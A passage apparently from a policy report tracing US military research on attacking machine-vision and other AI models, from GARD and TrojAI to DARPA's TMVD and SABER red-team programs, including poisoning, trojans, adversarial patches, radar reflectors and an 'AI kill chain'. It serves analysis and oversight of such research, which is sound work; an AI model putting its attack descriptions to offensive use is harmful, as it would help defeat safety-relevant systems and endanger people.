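GARD's contribution to *MetaPoison* looks small, because the paper appeared only four months after the assumed start date and reports many experiments, so the group probably began the work earlier. Gradient matching appeared five months later, but Jonas Geiping, then at the University of Siegen in Germany, had already used its central calculation, the angle between gradients, to reconstruct private training pictures. GARD excluded attacks on privacy from its scope, so this earlier use probably didn't come from the program.

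The case for crediting GARD is strongest for the triggered version, which Souri and colleagues published 18 months after the assumed start date. Other researchers had already shown how to plant a trojan without putting its trigger in the training data, but their method worked only about 4 percent of the time on networks trained from scratch, compared with an average of 80 percent for the new attack. GARD's money probably helped make clean-label poisoning more reliable, and perhaps reduced the resources it requires, but it didn't create the technique. A capable state laboratory could have made similar progress from the earlier papers. A small team would have gained more, because the researchers published working code for both gradient-matching attacks, and Geiping and colleagues also released their altered pictures.

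### What the results mean for newer models

The networks in these experiments date from 2014 to 2018, and the defenses are also several years old. All of the models classified whole images, and Geiping and colleagues limited their claims to that task, so their success rates are a poor guide to modern object detectors or to large models trained on both images and text. The attack may succeed less often against better defenses, or more often if an attacker has improved the method since.

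The attacks' need for access to the data is less likely to have changed. *MetaPoison* recommends that developers prevent any single source from supplying a large share of the training data, or even of one class. This would make it much harder for an attacker to alter half the images in a class, whatever method computes the changes. A military that trains on images from its own sensors is better protected, but it loses some of that protection if it starts from a public model or fills gaps in its data with images from the internet.

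## 2020 to 2024: military research aimed at hostile AI

GARD's rules barred its teams from inventing attacks. In 2020, as GARD was getting under way, DARPA offered researchers money to invent them in a much smaller program, Techniques for Machine Vision Disruption (TMVD).

### Disrupting a model nobody has seen

DARPA wanted ways to "disrupt neural net-based computer vision technology" without access to the model's training data or architecture, according to the announcement quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. An army facing a foreign drone would usually lack access to both. The press accounts mention no ban on querying the model, so the program seems to have allowed black-box attacks as well as blind ones, which use no queries.

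The technique was also supposed to be "universal", meaning that one pattern should work at different distances and angles, in different light, and when partly blocked from view. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Tech That Can Trick Computer Vision* adds that it should work on several kinds of neural network and show promise for video.

DARPA did not ask for control over which wrong answer a model gives. A vision model usually assigns a probability to each possible label and reports the label with the highest one. Suppose it gives "tank" 0.90, "truck" 0.06 and "building" 0.04. An attack that flattens these to 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34 would succeed, because someone hiding a tank only needs the model to stop reporting "tank".

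The agency planned to award up to $1 million for at most 18 months of work. In the first phase, researchers had to develop attack algorithms and show that the algorithms worked on at least three networks. In an optional second phase, they would investigate why the algorithms worked.

DARPA's stated purpose was defensive. Program manager Gregory Avicola told Nextgov that TMVD was basic research into the mathematical weaknesses of neural networks, and that it could lead to more trustworthy designs. This is plausible, since Athalye and colleagues had shown how much defenders can learn from a good attack. But TMVD's design fits both defense and offense. A tester normally has the model, so a method that works without it is more useful to someone attacking a foreign system, but a defender also has to know what an outsider can do, and GARD itself sought defenses against blind attacks.

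### From a defense to an attack on it

One award went to Amit Roy-Chowdhury and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, with PARC, a Xerox research company, as a partner. Ober (2020), in *UC Riverside computer scientists receive grant to improve security*, puts the grant at almost $1 million. Members of the team had just published a defense that learns which objects usually appear together and treats an out-of-place object, such as a boat floating in clouds, as suspicious. For TMVD, the team studied how an attacker could use the same information.

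Most attacks change only one object in a scene. If an attacker makes a car's software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the car may still stop because of the crosswalk next to it. The team's attack first learns which objects tend to occur together. It then chooses a false scene that fits those patterns, such as one with a speed limit sign and no crosswalk, and computes small changes to the picture that make a model detect that scene.

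UC Riverside reports three papers. The first found that attacks transfer better to an unfamiliar model when they change several objects consistently. The second, written with PARC, described an attack that needs no queries, each of which could alert the victim. The third presented an attack on video that needed 73 percent fewer attempts than earlier methods and succeeded more often. The university gives no success rates for the first two, so it is hard to judge how reliable those attacks had become.

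With these methods, an attacker needs to know less about the model but still has to get altered input to it. In the university's example, malicious software in a vehicle alters the pictures from the camera. Someone who can install that software has other ways to disable the vehicle. Without such access, the attacker would have to alter several real objects at once.

The project's researchers built a defense that checks context, then used that expertise to work out how attacks could pass the check, so that they could later build a better one. The published method would also help someone attack another country's detector if it relied on context.

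### A question about enemy target recognition

In 2021 a developer of American target recognition software asked the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC), which answers technical questions for the US Defense Department, how to defeat an enemy's automatic target recognition. The developer wanted to hide American forces from other countries' versions of the software. Piner and Motes (2021) completed the answer, *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield*, that August.

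Their public summary lists options without ranking them. Several attack the sensor by flooding it with light, by using near-infrared light, which many cameras register but people can't see, or by using retroreflectors, which send light back toward its source. The summary also lists masking, "specialized images to confuse AI/ML", labeling and future kinds of camouflage. Only the specialized images clearly belong to the research that GARD was collecting. The rest would work, if at all, by giving the model a bad picture.

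The summary attributes the findings to "open sources" but names none, so it is unclear whether the answer drew on GARD or TrojAI. It does show that by 2021 someone in American defense research was searching public literature for ways to defeat hostile AI. DSIAC (2022) featured the inquiry as "notable" in its newsletter the following January, which suggests the center expected it to interest other readers.

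### RAND's test of the battlefield case

A RAND study by Zhang and colleagues, published in December 2022, is the fullest public test of whether such attacks would work in war. In its scenario, American forces search for a valuable enemy asset using cameras, radar and intercepted communications. AI sorts the data, and people check only what it reports. The enemy wants the AI to miss the asset. For each kind of sensor, the team examined what an attack would require and whether a simpler method would work as well.

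In the camera trial with the Jeep, the printed patches failed at altitude, although the drone never flew higher than 400 feet. In the team's more realistic case, an aircraft watches from 25,000 feet and about 250 kilometers away. The enemy also can't control the camera's angle or zoom. Zhang and colleagues recommend running detectors at several image scales, since a pattern that works at one size is very unlikely to work at all of them.

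For radar, they studied corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes that return a radar pulse strongly. A reflector one foot wide can look as large on radar as an object of 500 square meters. The team trained a model to find military vehicles in radar images and then added simulated reflections. The model scored 57 percent on ordinary images and 32 percent when each vehicle had a reflector at its center. Reflectors scattered at random made no difference. After the team retrained the model on images with reflectors, its score recovered to 56 percent. A reflector also makes a bright spot in the image, which might prompt the inspection the enemy wanted to avoid.

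Other researchers had successfully attacked radar classifiers, but only by altering the image files. An enemy could instead transmit false radar signals, which can deceive human analysts as well as software. The team saw no reason why anyone with such a transmitter would fool only the AI.

The audio test compared a calculated attack with crude ones. The calculated attack adds faint static that makes software hear a different sentence. With it, the team turned a recording of "we plan on retreating" into one that the software transcribed as "continue forward", and people could hear no difference. The team then tried the same attack and three simple manipulations on software that identifies speakers, using recordings in Mandarin:

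| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the calculated attack, which was designed to fool transcription. Still, that attack needed full knowledge of the model, and it failed when the team sent it over a radio link. Lowering the sampling rate requires no knowledge of machine learning, and a 10 percent reduction noticeably hurt the software's performance without a listener hearing the change. The crude changes leave obvious statistical traces, however, while the calculated attack was much harder to distinguish from an ordinary recording. Zhang and colleagues considered audio the area where attacks were closest to practical use. They cited a newer method that needs only queries to the model and works through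 the air. It succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time, though in quiet rooms with the microphone next to the speaker.

An enemy who fools one sensor still has to fool the others, since a printed patch does not affect radar. The team warned against settling disagreements between sensors by majority vote. Its example was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, although nobody was attacking the car. The car had radar, a camera and a laser ranging system, and two of the three failed to recognize her correctly. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before impact and discarded its record of her movement each time. Combining sensors is therefore good protection only if the software keeps tracking objects while the sensors disagree.

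The study team concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply. Laboratory researchers can choose the distance and angle, and they usually test against a model that doesn't change. In war, the other side can retrain its model after it notices the attack, so the team expected any particular pattern to work only until that happened. The team also could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the papers included only the best examples.

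These arguments are strongest for long-range surveillance and weaker for small attack drones, which fly close enough for a camera to resolve a pattern on a roof. They also don't cover decoys. Armory's simulated overhead scenes suggest that an enemy who can't hide a vehicle might still be able to cause so many false alarms that the real one is hard to pick out.

### Tires and striped trucks

Russian forces have tried at least two ways of confusing machine vision in the war against Ukraine, both much cheaper than anything in the research. The first was putting car tires on parked bombers. When pictures appeared in 2023, The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that the tires might break up the aircraft's infrared outline and confuse image-matching cruise missiles, but called their effectiveness unknown. Schuyler Moore's remarks a year later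 are the main evidence for this explanation, though The Defense Post (2024) reported it only as the likely aim.

A missile that compares the view ahead with a stored picture may not use a neural network. In that case, research on adversarial examples would have little to do with any protection the tires provide. In March 2025, DARPA told potential bidders for SABER that attacks on battlefield AI had not been practically demonstrated in operational settings, so it evidently didn't count the tires as a demonstration.

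The second case dates from June 2026, when pictures showed Russian military trucks with bold black and white stripes. Ukraine was then using drones to attack supply vehicles up to 200 kilometers behind the front. According to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, the drones included the American-made Hornet, which reportedly lets an operator select a target, perhaps one that AI has flagged, and then flies into it.

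Two specialists told RFE/RL that the stripes could work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said that a detector learns the colors and textures in its training pictures, so an unfamiliar pattern would affect its performance. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin agreed but expected any one design to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and Russia could then change the paint. A truck with a swirling pattern had already appeared.

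Ukrainian analysts dismissed the pattern in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*, pointing out that First World War navies used such patterns to mislead optical rangefinders and that machine vision works on different principles. That is true, but it doesn't answer De Cubber, whose argument depends only on the pattern being unfamiliar. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* makes the better objections that thermal cameras may hardly register the paint and that people can spot a striped truck more easily than a green one. Since Ukraine says that a human authorizes every strike, the paint could even help the attacker, though nobody has published a test of it.

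Neither measure seems to draw on GARD, TrojAI or related research. No report identifies a model used to compute the stripes, and the designs look like copies of old naval paint. This is weak evidence, because Russia would have no reason to publicize a connection. But both measures can be explained without that research, since anyone who knows that a detector learns from pictures can guess that an odd-looking truck may confuse it.

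### A sample of military and foreign work

Evidence that researchers used the programs' outputs is scattered. The works described here came from general searches for military uses of adversarial camouflage and were not chosen to be representative. The searches did not target Chinese military universities, or papers that used ART, Armory, APRICOT or TrojAI's models. The sample contains no Chinese military work, but this is not evidence that such work is rare.

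American interest in the subject is older than GARD. In October 2018, four months before DARPA's solicitation, the Office of Naval Research gave Decisive Analytics Corporation a small-business contract for a portable kit, called CLOAK, to camouflage vehicles. According to Daigle (2018), the company planned to train two classifiers on military and commercial vehicles, generate three-dimensional images of them, and compute patterns that would fool computers in the physical world. This was only the first phase of a contract, and its outcome is unclear.

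In his master's thesis, *Negative, suppression is VOID*, Marine Corps major Brian Strom (2021) argued openly for attacking enemy AI. Troops fire at enemy soldiers to make them keep their heads down while the troops move. Because machines feel no fear, Strom argued that soldiers would have to learn to deceive them, and that the United States should invest in military uses of attacks on machine learning. He compared adversarial examples with data poisoning, but only on simulated data and simple classifiers. Staff at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center, met with him weekly and helped with the code and the mathematics. He also singled out DARPA's work with Intel and Georgia Tech on secure AI, almost certainly a reference to GARD, as particularly interesting. The thesis is student work rather than policy, but it shows an officer who wanted to attack enemy AI learning from people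 and programs concerned with protecting AI.

A May 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, an association that publishes on naval affairs, proposed hiding American ships and aircraft from Chinese detection software. If a model has learned that warships are gray and container ships are black, blue or green, a navy might repaint a destroyer or add removable structures to change its outline. The main difficulty, which the article acknowledges, is that the Navy would have neither the Chinese model nor its outputs and would have to practice on its best guess at the model. The article names no tool for doing so, though ART would be an obvious choice. It also wrongly claims that no public research exists on attacking radar classifiers. Zhang and colleagues cite two such papers.

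Other American organizations were more concerned with the risk to their own side. *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note by Yu and Chopra from the Army's engineering research center, starts from American analysts' growing dependence on these algorithms. *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, from IQT, the investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, examines patches that hide aircraft and whether software can detect the patches. Braunegg and colleagues had found that software could detect them.

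*Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (2022) addresses that weakness. Its method, intended for aircraft and other large equipment, increases a detector's error while limiting how noticeable the patch's colors are. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) attacks software that finds vehicles in overhead images. It is framed mainly as a test of detectors' robustness, but it also mentions military camouflage as a possible advantage.

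The best-described foreign example comes from UNSW Canberra, the university campus that educates Australia's officer cadets. In *The Race to Robustness*, Farlow, Garratt and colleagues (2023) wanted to disguise cars, tanks and ships without touching them. They used an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method to alter one to four small circular regions anywhere in a picture. This lowered the models' confidence in the correct label by an average of 40 percentage points, compared with 21 points for regions of random noise. Patterns computed on one model also lowered confidence on two others, by 25 and 50 points.

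Those figures overstate what an army would gain. A model whose confidence falls from 87 to 47 percent may still give the right label, if no other label scores higher. The results also varied widely from picture to picture, and the team left physical tests for later. The models relied heavily on the churning water around a ship, a weakness that resembles TrojAI's natural trojans. An attacker might therefore do well to alter only the water.

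| Work | What it aims to disguise or attack | Documented link to GARD or TrojAI |
|---|---|---|
| CLOAK, as reported by Daigle | Vehicles | None; it began before both programs |
| Strom | Simple classifiers, on simulated data | Mentions what is almost certainly GARD |
| *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* | Aircraft and other large equipment | None established |
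| Zhang and colleagues | A Jeep, radar images of vehicles, voices | Cite APRICOT as an earlier real-world test |
| Farlow and colleagues | Cars, tanks and ships | Name ART as a collection of attacks |
| *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* | Vehicles seen from above | None established |

Other military studies have run their attacks with ART, but the works in this sample that are linked to ART only mention it. Farlow and colleagues name ART and a rival library, CleverHans, as sources of more than ninety kinds of attack, but don't say that they used either. None of the works has an established link to Armory or to TrojAI's models. The sample reaches the second step on the evidence ladder for spillover, research on military-type targets, but GARD's products have only a small part in that research. The sample contains no case in which a body with an offensive mission adopted GARD's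 products.

### Tools without a side

DARPA expected attackers to use public tools. In 2020 it was planning research on how to work out, from a deceptive input, what tools an attacker had used and perhaps who the attacker was. Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020) reports the agency's reasoning that a slightly modified public tool would point to someone skilled enough to adapt existing work, while an unfamiliar kind of attack would suggest more skill and significant resources. At the time, GARD was paying for publicly available attack methods to be collected and maintained.

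The ART library helps defenders as well as attackers. A Chinese engineer building ship-recognition software can use it to find the patterns that fool the software, then train the software to resist them before an American ship uses one. The same engineer can also run ART against a substitute for an American detector. An American engineer can use the library in the same two ways.

Publishing HEART, the Pentagon testers' selection from ART, also lets foreign attackers see which attacks American systems have probably already faced and look for others.

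## 2025 to 2026: SABER and the move to operational attack tools

Libraries such as ART and HEART compute an attack, but the user still has to reach the target and get the altered input to its sensors. In 2025 DARPA started Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a program that funds both steps. SABER is meant to build an AI red team that attacks American ground vehicles and drones under realistic conditions. DARPA announced the program that January in a notice to industry, *Future Program* (2025), and asked for proposals on March 12 in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025).

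### From altered images to an "AI kill chain"

DARPA justified the program by arguing that nobody knew how dangerous attacks on AI would be in war. Researchers had mostly tested these attacks with full knowledge of the model and full control over its input. They had rarely worked out how an attacker would obtain the model's weights, or how well a printed pattern would work on a moving camera in changing light. DARPA treated their results as an upper limit and wanted to know how close a real attacker could get to it. Zhang and colleagues had already found a large gap when their printed patches stopped working at altitude.

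SABER's red team combines four kinds of tools. Physical tools change the scene, for example with printed patterns or projected light. Adversarial AI calculates which changes will mislead the model. Cyber tools break into the computers that store the data or run the model. Electronic warfare tools disrupt sensors with directed energy, such as radio waves. DARPA calls a sequence of these attacks an "AI kill chain", after the military term for the steps from finding a target to destroying it.

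Several of DARPA's examples could form one attack chain. The red team breaks into a vehicle's computer and copies the weights of its vision model. With this white-box access, it computes a patch for that particular model, prints it on glare-resistant material, and places it beside the route. The vehicle mistakes the patch for an obstacle and slows down.

In another of DARPA's examples, the attacker breaks into the data store that developers use to retrain a vehicle's model and poisons the data. The retrained model does badly in one kind of environment but still performs well on the test range, so its owners notice nothing wrong. This resembles a trojan, with the environment as the trigger. A bidder asked whether the vehicle's developers would be certain to train on the poisoned data. DARPA made no promise in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)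 Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), but said it would test poisoned data pipelines.

SABER's program manager is Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel. His slides for potential bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), mark eight points where an attacker could interfere with a system. One point covers adversarial patches and backdoor triggers, the subjects of the two earlier programs, as ways to make a deployed model fail. Most of the others are outside the model, such as the database of training pictures or the link that carries sensor readings to the software.

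The red team may use any of these routes, but it has to cause the failure through the AI. It can change a model's weights so that a vehicle steers badly, but it can't hack the steering directly. DARPA also ruled out cyberattacks on the other side's command posts. These limits keep the exercises focused on weaknesses that ordinary security tests miss. They also mean that SABER can't settle one doubt Zhang and colleagues raised about whether an enemy who had broken into a network would bother with the AI when more destructive options were available.

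### The teams and the two exercises

On the red team, several contractors develop attack techniques, another contractor combines them into a toolkit, and a government team plans the attacks and carries them out with the contractors' help. The government team may include staff from national laboratories and federally funded research centers. The blue team consists of the developers of the vehicles and drones, who already work on other government projects and provide their systems as targets.

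Bastian told bidders that he eventually wants the toolkit to include an AI agent that receives information about a target system and recommends which attacks to use. DARPA also told bidders that a key product was a scalable toolkit that could outlast the program.

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools and techniques, which gives a baseline. It uses the new ones in the other three.

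In the first exercise, a ground vehicle drives itself across rough terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. According to Bastian, the team does this by disturbing the software that works out where the vehicle is and what lies around it. If its estimates become less certain or it detects obstacles that aren't there, the route planner may slow the vehicle or turn it away.

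One bidder assumed that the target would be a vehicle from RACER, an earlier DARPA program on off-road driving, and DARPA's answer didn't correct the assumption. Daigle (2026) reports in *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* that RACER produced driving software that works on any vehicle with suitable sensors, and that companies that grew out of the program are building a market for it. One of these companies came from the University of Washington in Seattle, and DARPA told SABER's bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle, which fits the bidder's assumption but doesn't confirm it. If the assumption is correct, a weakness that the red team finds in the test vehicle could exist in every other vehicle with the same software.

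The second exercise uses small helicopter-type drones that can complete a reconnaissance or strike mission after an enemy has jammed their radio link. The red team tries to make the missions fail. DARPA told bidders to expect small classification or detection models on board and excluded large language models.

Under the solicitation, the red team works without several things that GARD's testers could assume they would have. It receives no passwords or copy of the model's weights before it attacks, and nobody installs a backdoor in a sensor for it. The contractors get only general information about the target. DARPA said it might supply a stand-in system for practice but advised bidders to bring their own.

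DARPA also told bidders that the experiments would cover white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, which seems to conflict with withholding the weights. The red team will probably get more information in some runs than in others, since DARPA said it wanted to examine the effect of different access levels. It didn't define "hidden-box", but the order of the list suggests blind access. If DARPA ever released the results, they could show how much limited knowledge of a real vehicle weakens an attack. Zhang and colleagues could measure that effect only on a small image classifier.

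DARPA expected the target ground vehicle and drones to carry ordinary and thermal cameras, and the ground vehicle to also have satellite positioning, radar and a laser ranging system. A bidder asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough, and the agency answered that the red team would have to consider several. DARPA also planned to judge each attack's effect on any person supervising the system, which matters because an attack that fools the software may still look suspicious to a human.

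### How SABER scores an attack

DARPA rates the red team with the AI Red Team Effectiveness Metric:

$$\mathrm{ARTE}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}.$$

$P$ is the share of normal performance that the target keeps under attack. If a vehicle averages 20 kilometers an hour normally and 10 under attack, $P$ is 0.5. $T$ and $C$ are the time and money needed to prepare and deliver the attack, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. The three weights, written $\theta$, add up to one and reflect how much each quantity matters in the exercise. A lower $P$, $T$ or $C$ makes the denominator smaller and the score higher.

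Suppose the weights are equal. In the baseline experiment the vehicle keeps 80 percent of its speed, and the attack takes half the maximum time and money. The score is 1/((0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3) = 1.67. If a better attack cuts the vehicle to 50 percent of its speed for the same time and money, the score rises to 2.0, an increase of 20 percent.

DARPA wanted the score to rise 10 percent above the baseline by month three, 20 percent by month six and 40 percent by month nine. If time and cost stayed the same in this example, the vehicle could keep no more than 64, 50 and 29 percent of its speed, respectively, to meet those targets.

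The red team can also raise its score without doing more damage. If the vehicle still keeps 80 percent of its speed but the attack needs only 35 percent of the maximum time and money, the score is again 2.0. This makes some sense, because a cheap attack that slows every truck in a convoy may be worth more than an expensive one that stops a single truck. But a reader told only that the red team had become 20 percent more effective couldn't tell whether its attacks did more damage or needed less time and money.

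In extreme cases, the formula gives absurd results. If doing nothing counts as zero time and zero cost, then $P$ is 1 and the score is 3, higher than any in the example. An attack that stops the vehicle completely but takes the maximum time and money scores only 1.5, less than the baseline. Without a minimum level of damage, the score would mean little. DARPA put off rescaling time and cost until after the baseline experiment, and Bastian's slides include a "feasibility boundary" that might exclude such cases.

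Bastian also defined $P$ differently for the drones, as the failure rate under attack divided by the normal success rate. A more damaging attack then raises $P$ and lowers the score. The solicitation's definition is the sensible one. Under it, if drones normally complete 80 percent of their missions and complete 40 percent under attack, $P$ is 0.5.

GARD's main scores measured how much accuracy a defense restored, so its testbed measured attack strength only as a step toward that. SABER measures the attack itself, including the resources needed to deliver it, which a commander planning a real attack would also want to know.

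### GARD's rules reversed

On almost every point that determined what GARD could give an attacker, DARPA chose the opposite rule for SABER:

| | GARD (2019) | SABER (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | Defenses and a testbed for them | Attack techniques and a toolkit |
| New attacks | Out of scope | Required |
| Military systems | Out of scope | The targets of both exercises |
| Access to the target | The testbed supplies the model | The red team has to gain access |
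| Defense | The purpose of the program | Out of scope |
| Publication | No restrictions planned | Only with DARPA's permission |
| Secrecy | Fundamental research | Work up to the level of Secret |

These differences follow from the choice of target. GARD's tests on civilian data revealed little about any American weapon, but SABER's results will show how to stop particular military vehicles. DARPA expected SABER's research either to fall outside the definition of fundamental research or to reveal how systems critical to defense perform. It had reserved a similar restriction for unusual GARD proposals, but it restricted all of SABER.

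Each lead contractor had to be an American organization able to store Secret material, with at least three key managers who were citizens with Secret clearances. Anyone who attends the exercises also needs a clearance. Foreign organizations can't take part, although permanent residents may contribute to some unclassified work. Universities that join must submit their papers to DARPA for approval, whereas Goldstein's group could publish new poisoning attacks and their code while receiving GARD money.

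Any government can download ART, but SABER's toolkit should stay with the agencies and contractors that DARPA approves, unless someone leaks or steals it. This secrecy limits how much the toolkit helps America's rivals, but it also makes any offensive use by the United States harder for outsiders to detect. If the red team found a flaw that American and foreign drones shared, the Pentagon could repair its own drones without disclosing the flaw.

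### Testing American systems or preparing to attack others

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes the official purpose as defensive. In it, Bastian says, "Our warfighters deserve to know the AI they're using is secure." He told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that the Army wants soldiers and robotic vehicles to work in the same units, with resupply and casualty evacuation as possible tasks. The Army has good reason to find out whether a printed sheet can stop such a vehicle before an enemy does.

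DARPA also published answers to about a hundred questions from bidders, and some of them read more like descriptions of an offensive program. When one bidder asked whether SABER wanted only attack methods or also evaluation and defense, DARPA replied that it "is interested in vulnerability assessment, but is not interested in defense". This probably describes a division of labor, since DARPA said in another answer that making the blue team's systems more robust was out of scope but that the red team would certainly share feedback with the blue team. Security testers often work this way, finding the faults and leaving the owner to repair them.

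Another bidder asked about ways of attacking "adversarial AI Enabled UAS", meaning drones, and DARPA answered that these were "certainly within scope". "Adversarial" most naturally means "belonging to an enemy", and on that reading DARPA was willing to pay for a way of attacking foreign drones. But the red team's adversary in the second exercise is an American drone, so DARPA may have meant only that bidders could propose attacks on drones. The solicitation had already made that clear, though, so a bidder would hardly have needed to ask. Still, the answer is one line in a long list of hurried replies, and nothing in the solicitation's goals or schedule involves a foreign system.

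The agency also gave a non-exhaustive list of three intended recipients. DOT&E and an Army office that imitates enemy threats for training and tests both have obvious uses for a red-team toolkit. The third is US Cyber Command, which conducts offensive cyber operations and defends the military's networks. SIGNAL Media reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, is also a partner. Cyber Command and the NSA could use SABER's tools to test American AI, attack foreign AI, or both.

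Cyber Command's place on the list is the closest the public evidence comes to showing the third step toward spillover, adoption by a body with an offensive mission. But the list reflects only what DARPA planned before it had awarded any contracts. Cyber Command would also be receiving SABER's toolkit, which may or may not contain anything from GARD or TrojAI.

The design of the tools can't settle the question. DARPA looked for bidders who could attack with little knowledge of the target, and it listed offensive cyber skills among the useful technologies. It wanted attacks "that can be 'generic'", meaning usable against a variety of systems, and put their effectiveness in operations ahead of mathematical guarantees. Bastian chose two very different vehicles partly because methods that worked on both should also work on new battlefield systems. These choices would make the red team better at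 testing the next American drone and would also reduce the work of adapting the methods to a Chinese or Russian one.

An attacker with GARD's products would have had to work out access and delivery on their own. An attacker with SABER's toolkit would mainly lack intelligence about the particular foreign target, such as its sensors, its model and how its operators use it. The exercises don't appear to collect that intelligence, but Cyber Command and the National Security Agency are among the organizations best placed to supply it.

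### Contracts and progress

DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates BAE Systems' $3.9 million contract to February 1, 2026. HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026), a record of that contract, lists 51 bids and an end date of January 31, 2028. Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories received $4.7 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. BidPulsar, which tracks government contracts, gives that award the same date as BAE's.

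In May, the research software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead the development of physical attack techniques. Its partner, Scientific Systems Company, specializes in autonomous systems. None of these accounts identifies the contractor that will combine everyone's techniques into the toolkit.

The three awards add up to about $12.6 million over two years, not much more than the $10 million the Pentagon requested for GARD in fiscal 2024 alone. DARPA may have made other awards, and the total excludes funding for the government team and the developers who provide the targets. Still, the public contracts are small for a program that has to attack real vehicles in the field.

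Announcements of the awards tend to stress protection. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) describes the work as defense in its headline, although BAE's task is to develop techniques for finding and exploiting weaknesses. The article's contact for inquiries is BAE's business in countermeasures and "electromagnetic attack". Engineers there could apply what they learn under SABER to other work, within the limits of classification. That would be spillover through an organization and its people, but its source would be SABER itself. No public evidence shows that this has happened.

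If the four months of preparation began on February 1, the first exercise started in June 2026. Its baseline experiment would have taken place that month and its second in August, with the other two due in November 2026 and February 2027. The drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. So by early October 2026 the red team could have completed two of the eight experiments, using only existing tools in the first. DARPA does not appear to have published any results, and under its rules it may never publish the important ones.

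### What connects SABER to GARD and TrojAI

GARD and SABER come from the same part of DARPA, the Information Innovation Office, but there is little evidence that SABER grew out of GARD. In its January 2025 notice, DARPA cited four papers to show that AI is vulnerable. The oldest is the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and his co-authors that introduced the fast gradient sign method. For data poisoning, DARPA cited *Poison Frogs*, which Goldstein's group published before GARD existed. The other two papers, on physical patches and on stealing models, date from 2021 and 2024, and neither has an established link to GARD or TrojAI.

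This choice of papers suggests that DARPA could have justified SABER without either program, though four citations in a short notice are a poor guide to what its staff had read. DARPA complained that earlier research took place under unrealistically controlled conditions, which is true of much of the work GARD funded. SABER does follow from GARD in the sense that it addresses the questions about real systems that GARD's rules had excluded.

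DARPA also asked industry about existing tools in a separate request for information, *Techniques and Tools for Vulnerability Assessment of AI-enabled Systems*. It told SABER's bidders that the request was "directly related" and that the replies would inform its staff about what was available. ART would be an obvious tool to include in such a survey, but DARPA's answer to the bidders doesn't name any tools or show that the red team adopted any.

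SABER's most direct link to a particular tool is slight. On a slide about gaps in the Pentagon's ability to test AI, Bastian credited one picture to ART's documentation and another to Counterfit, a Microsoft tool for attacking models. He claimed on the same slide that no adequate tools exist for red-teaming in the field, so he evidently knew of ART and considered it insufficient for SABER's purpose.

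The red team could still have used ART in the baseline experiment, because it was to use only existing tools. A free library with dozens of attacks would be a natural choice, and HEART already offers a selection for the Pentagon's testers. If the team used either, GARD helped set the baseline that SABER's contractors have to beat by 40 percent. That it used them is a guess about what a competent team would do, and no public record confirms it.

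DOT&E is a firmer link between GARD and SABER, because it already directs its readers to GARD's tools and DARPA intends to give it SABER's. However, its job is to test American systems, not to attack foreign ones.

It is harder to trace whether people moved from GARD and TrojAI to SABER. Bastian managed neither earlier program. BAE, Lockheed Martin, Kitware and Scientific Systems Company were not among TrojAI's four lead performers, but they or their staff may have worked on either program in another role. Continuity is more likely in the government team, which DARPA planned to draw from national laboratories, federally funded research centers and university-affiliated laboratories. TrojAI's test partners included one of each (Sandia, the Software Engineering Institute and APL), and MITRE, which worked on GARD, runs several of the federally funded centers. Experts who had spent years building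 trojaned models or testing printed patches would be useful to SABER's red team. DARPA has not said which institutions it chose.

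## 2025 to 2026: proposals and policy for attacking rivals' AI

DARPA's documents leave it unclear whether anyone will use SABER's tools against foreign systems. Officials, lawyers and researchers outside the agency have also written about attacking a rival's AI, and at least one openly argues for it.

### Three aims under one name

The term "counter-AI" covers three aims, and an army facing enemy drones might pursue all of them:

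- Protecting its own AI, for example by testing whether a printed patch fools its own drones.
- Stopping the enemy's use of AI, for example by jamming the drones' radio links or bombing the data center that supports them.
- Attacking the enemy's models, for example by poisoning the pictures on which the enemy trains its drones.

Jamming and bombing require no machine learning research, so any spillover from GARD or TrojAI would mainly involve attacks on the enemy's models.

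The word "offensive" can describe defensive measures. In a 2025 essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, a former leader of the CIA's digital work urged organizations to "develop offensive capabilities" in counter-AI, meaning red teams that test an organization's own systems.

### What Congress and Cyber Command have said

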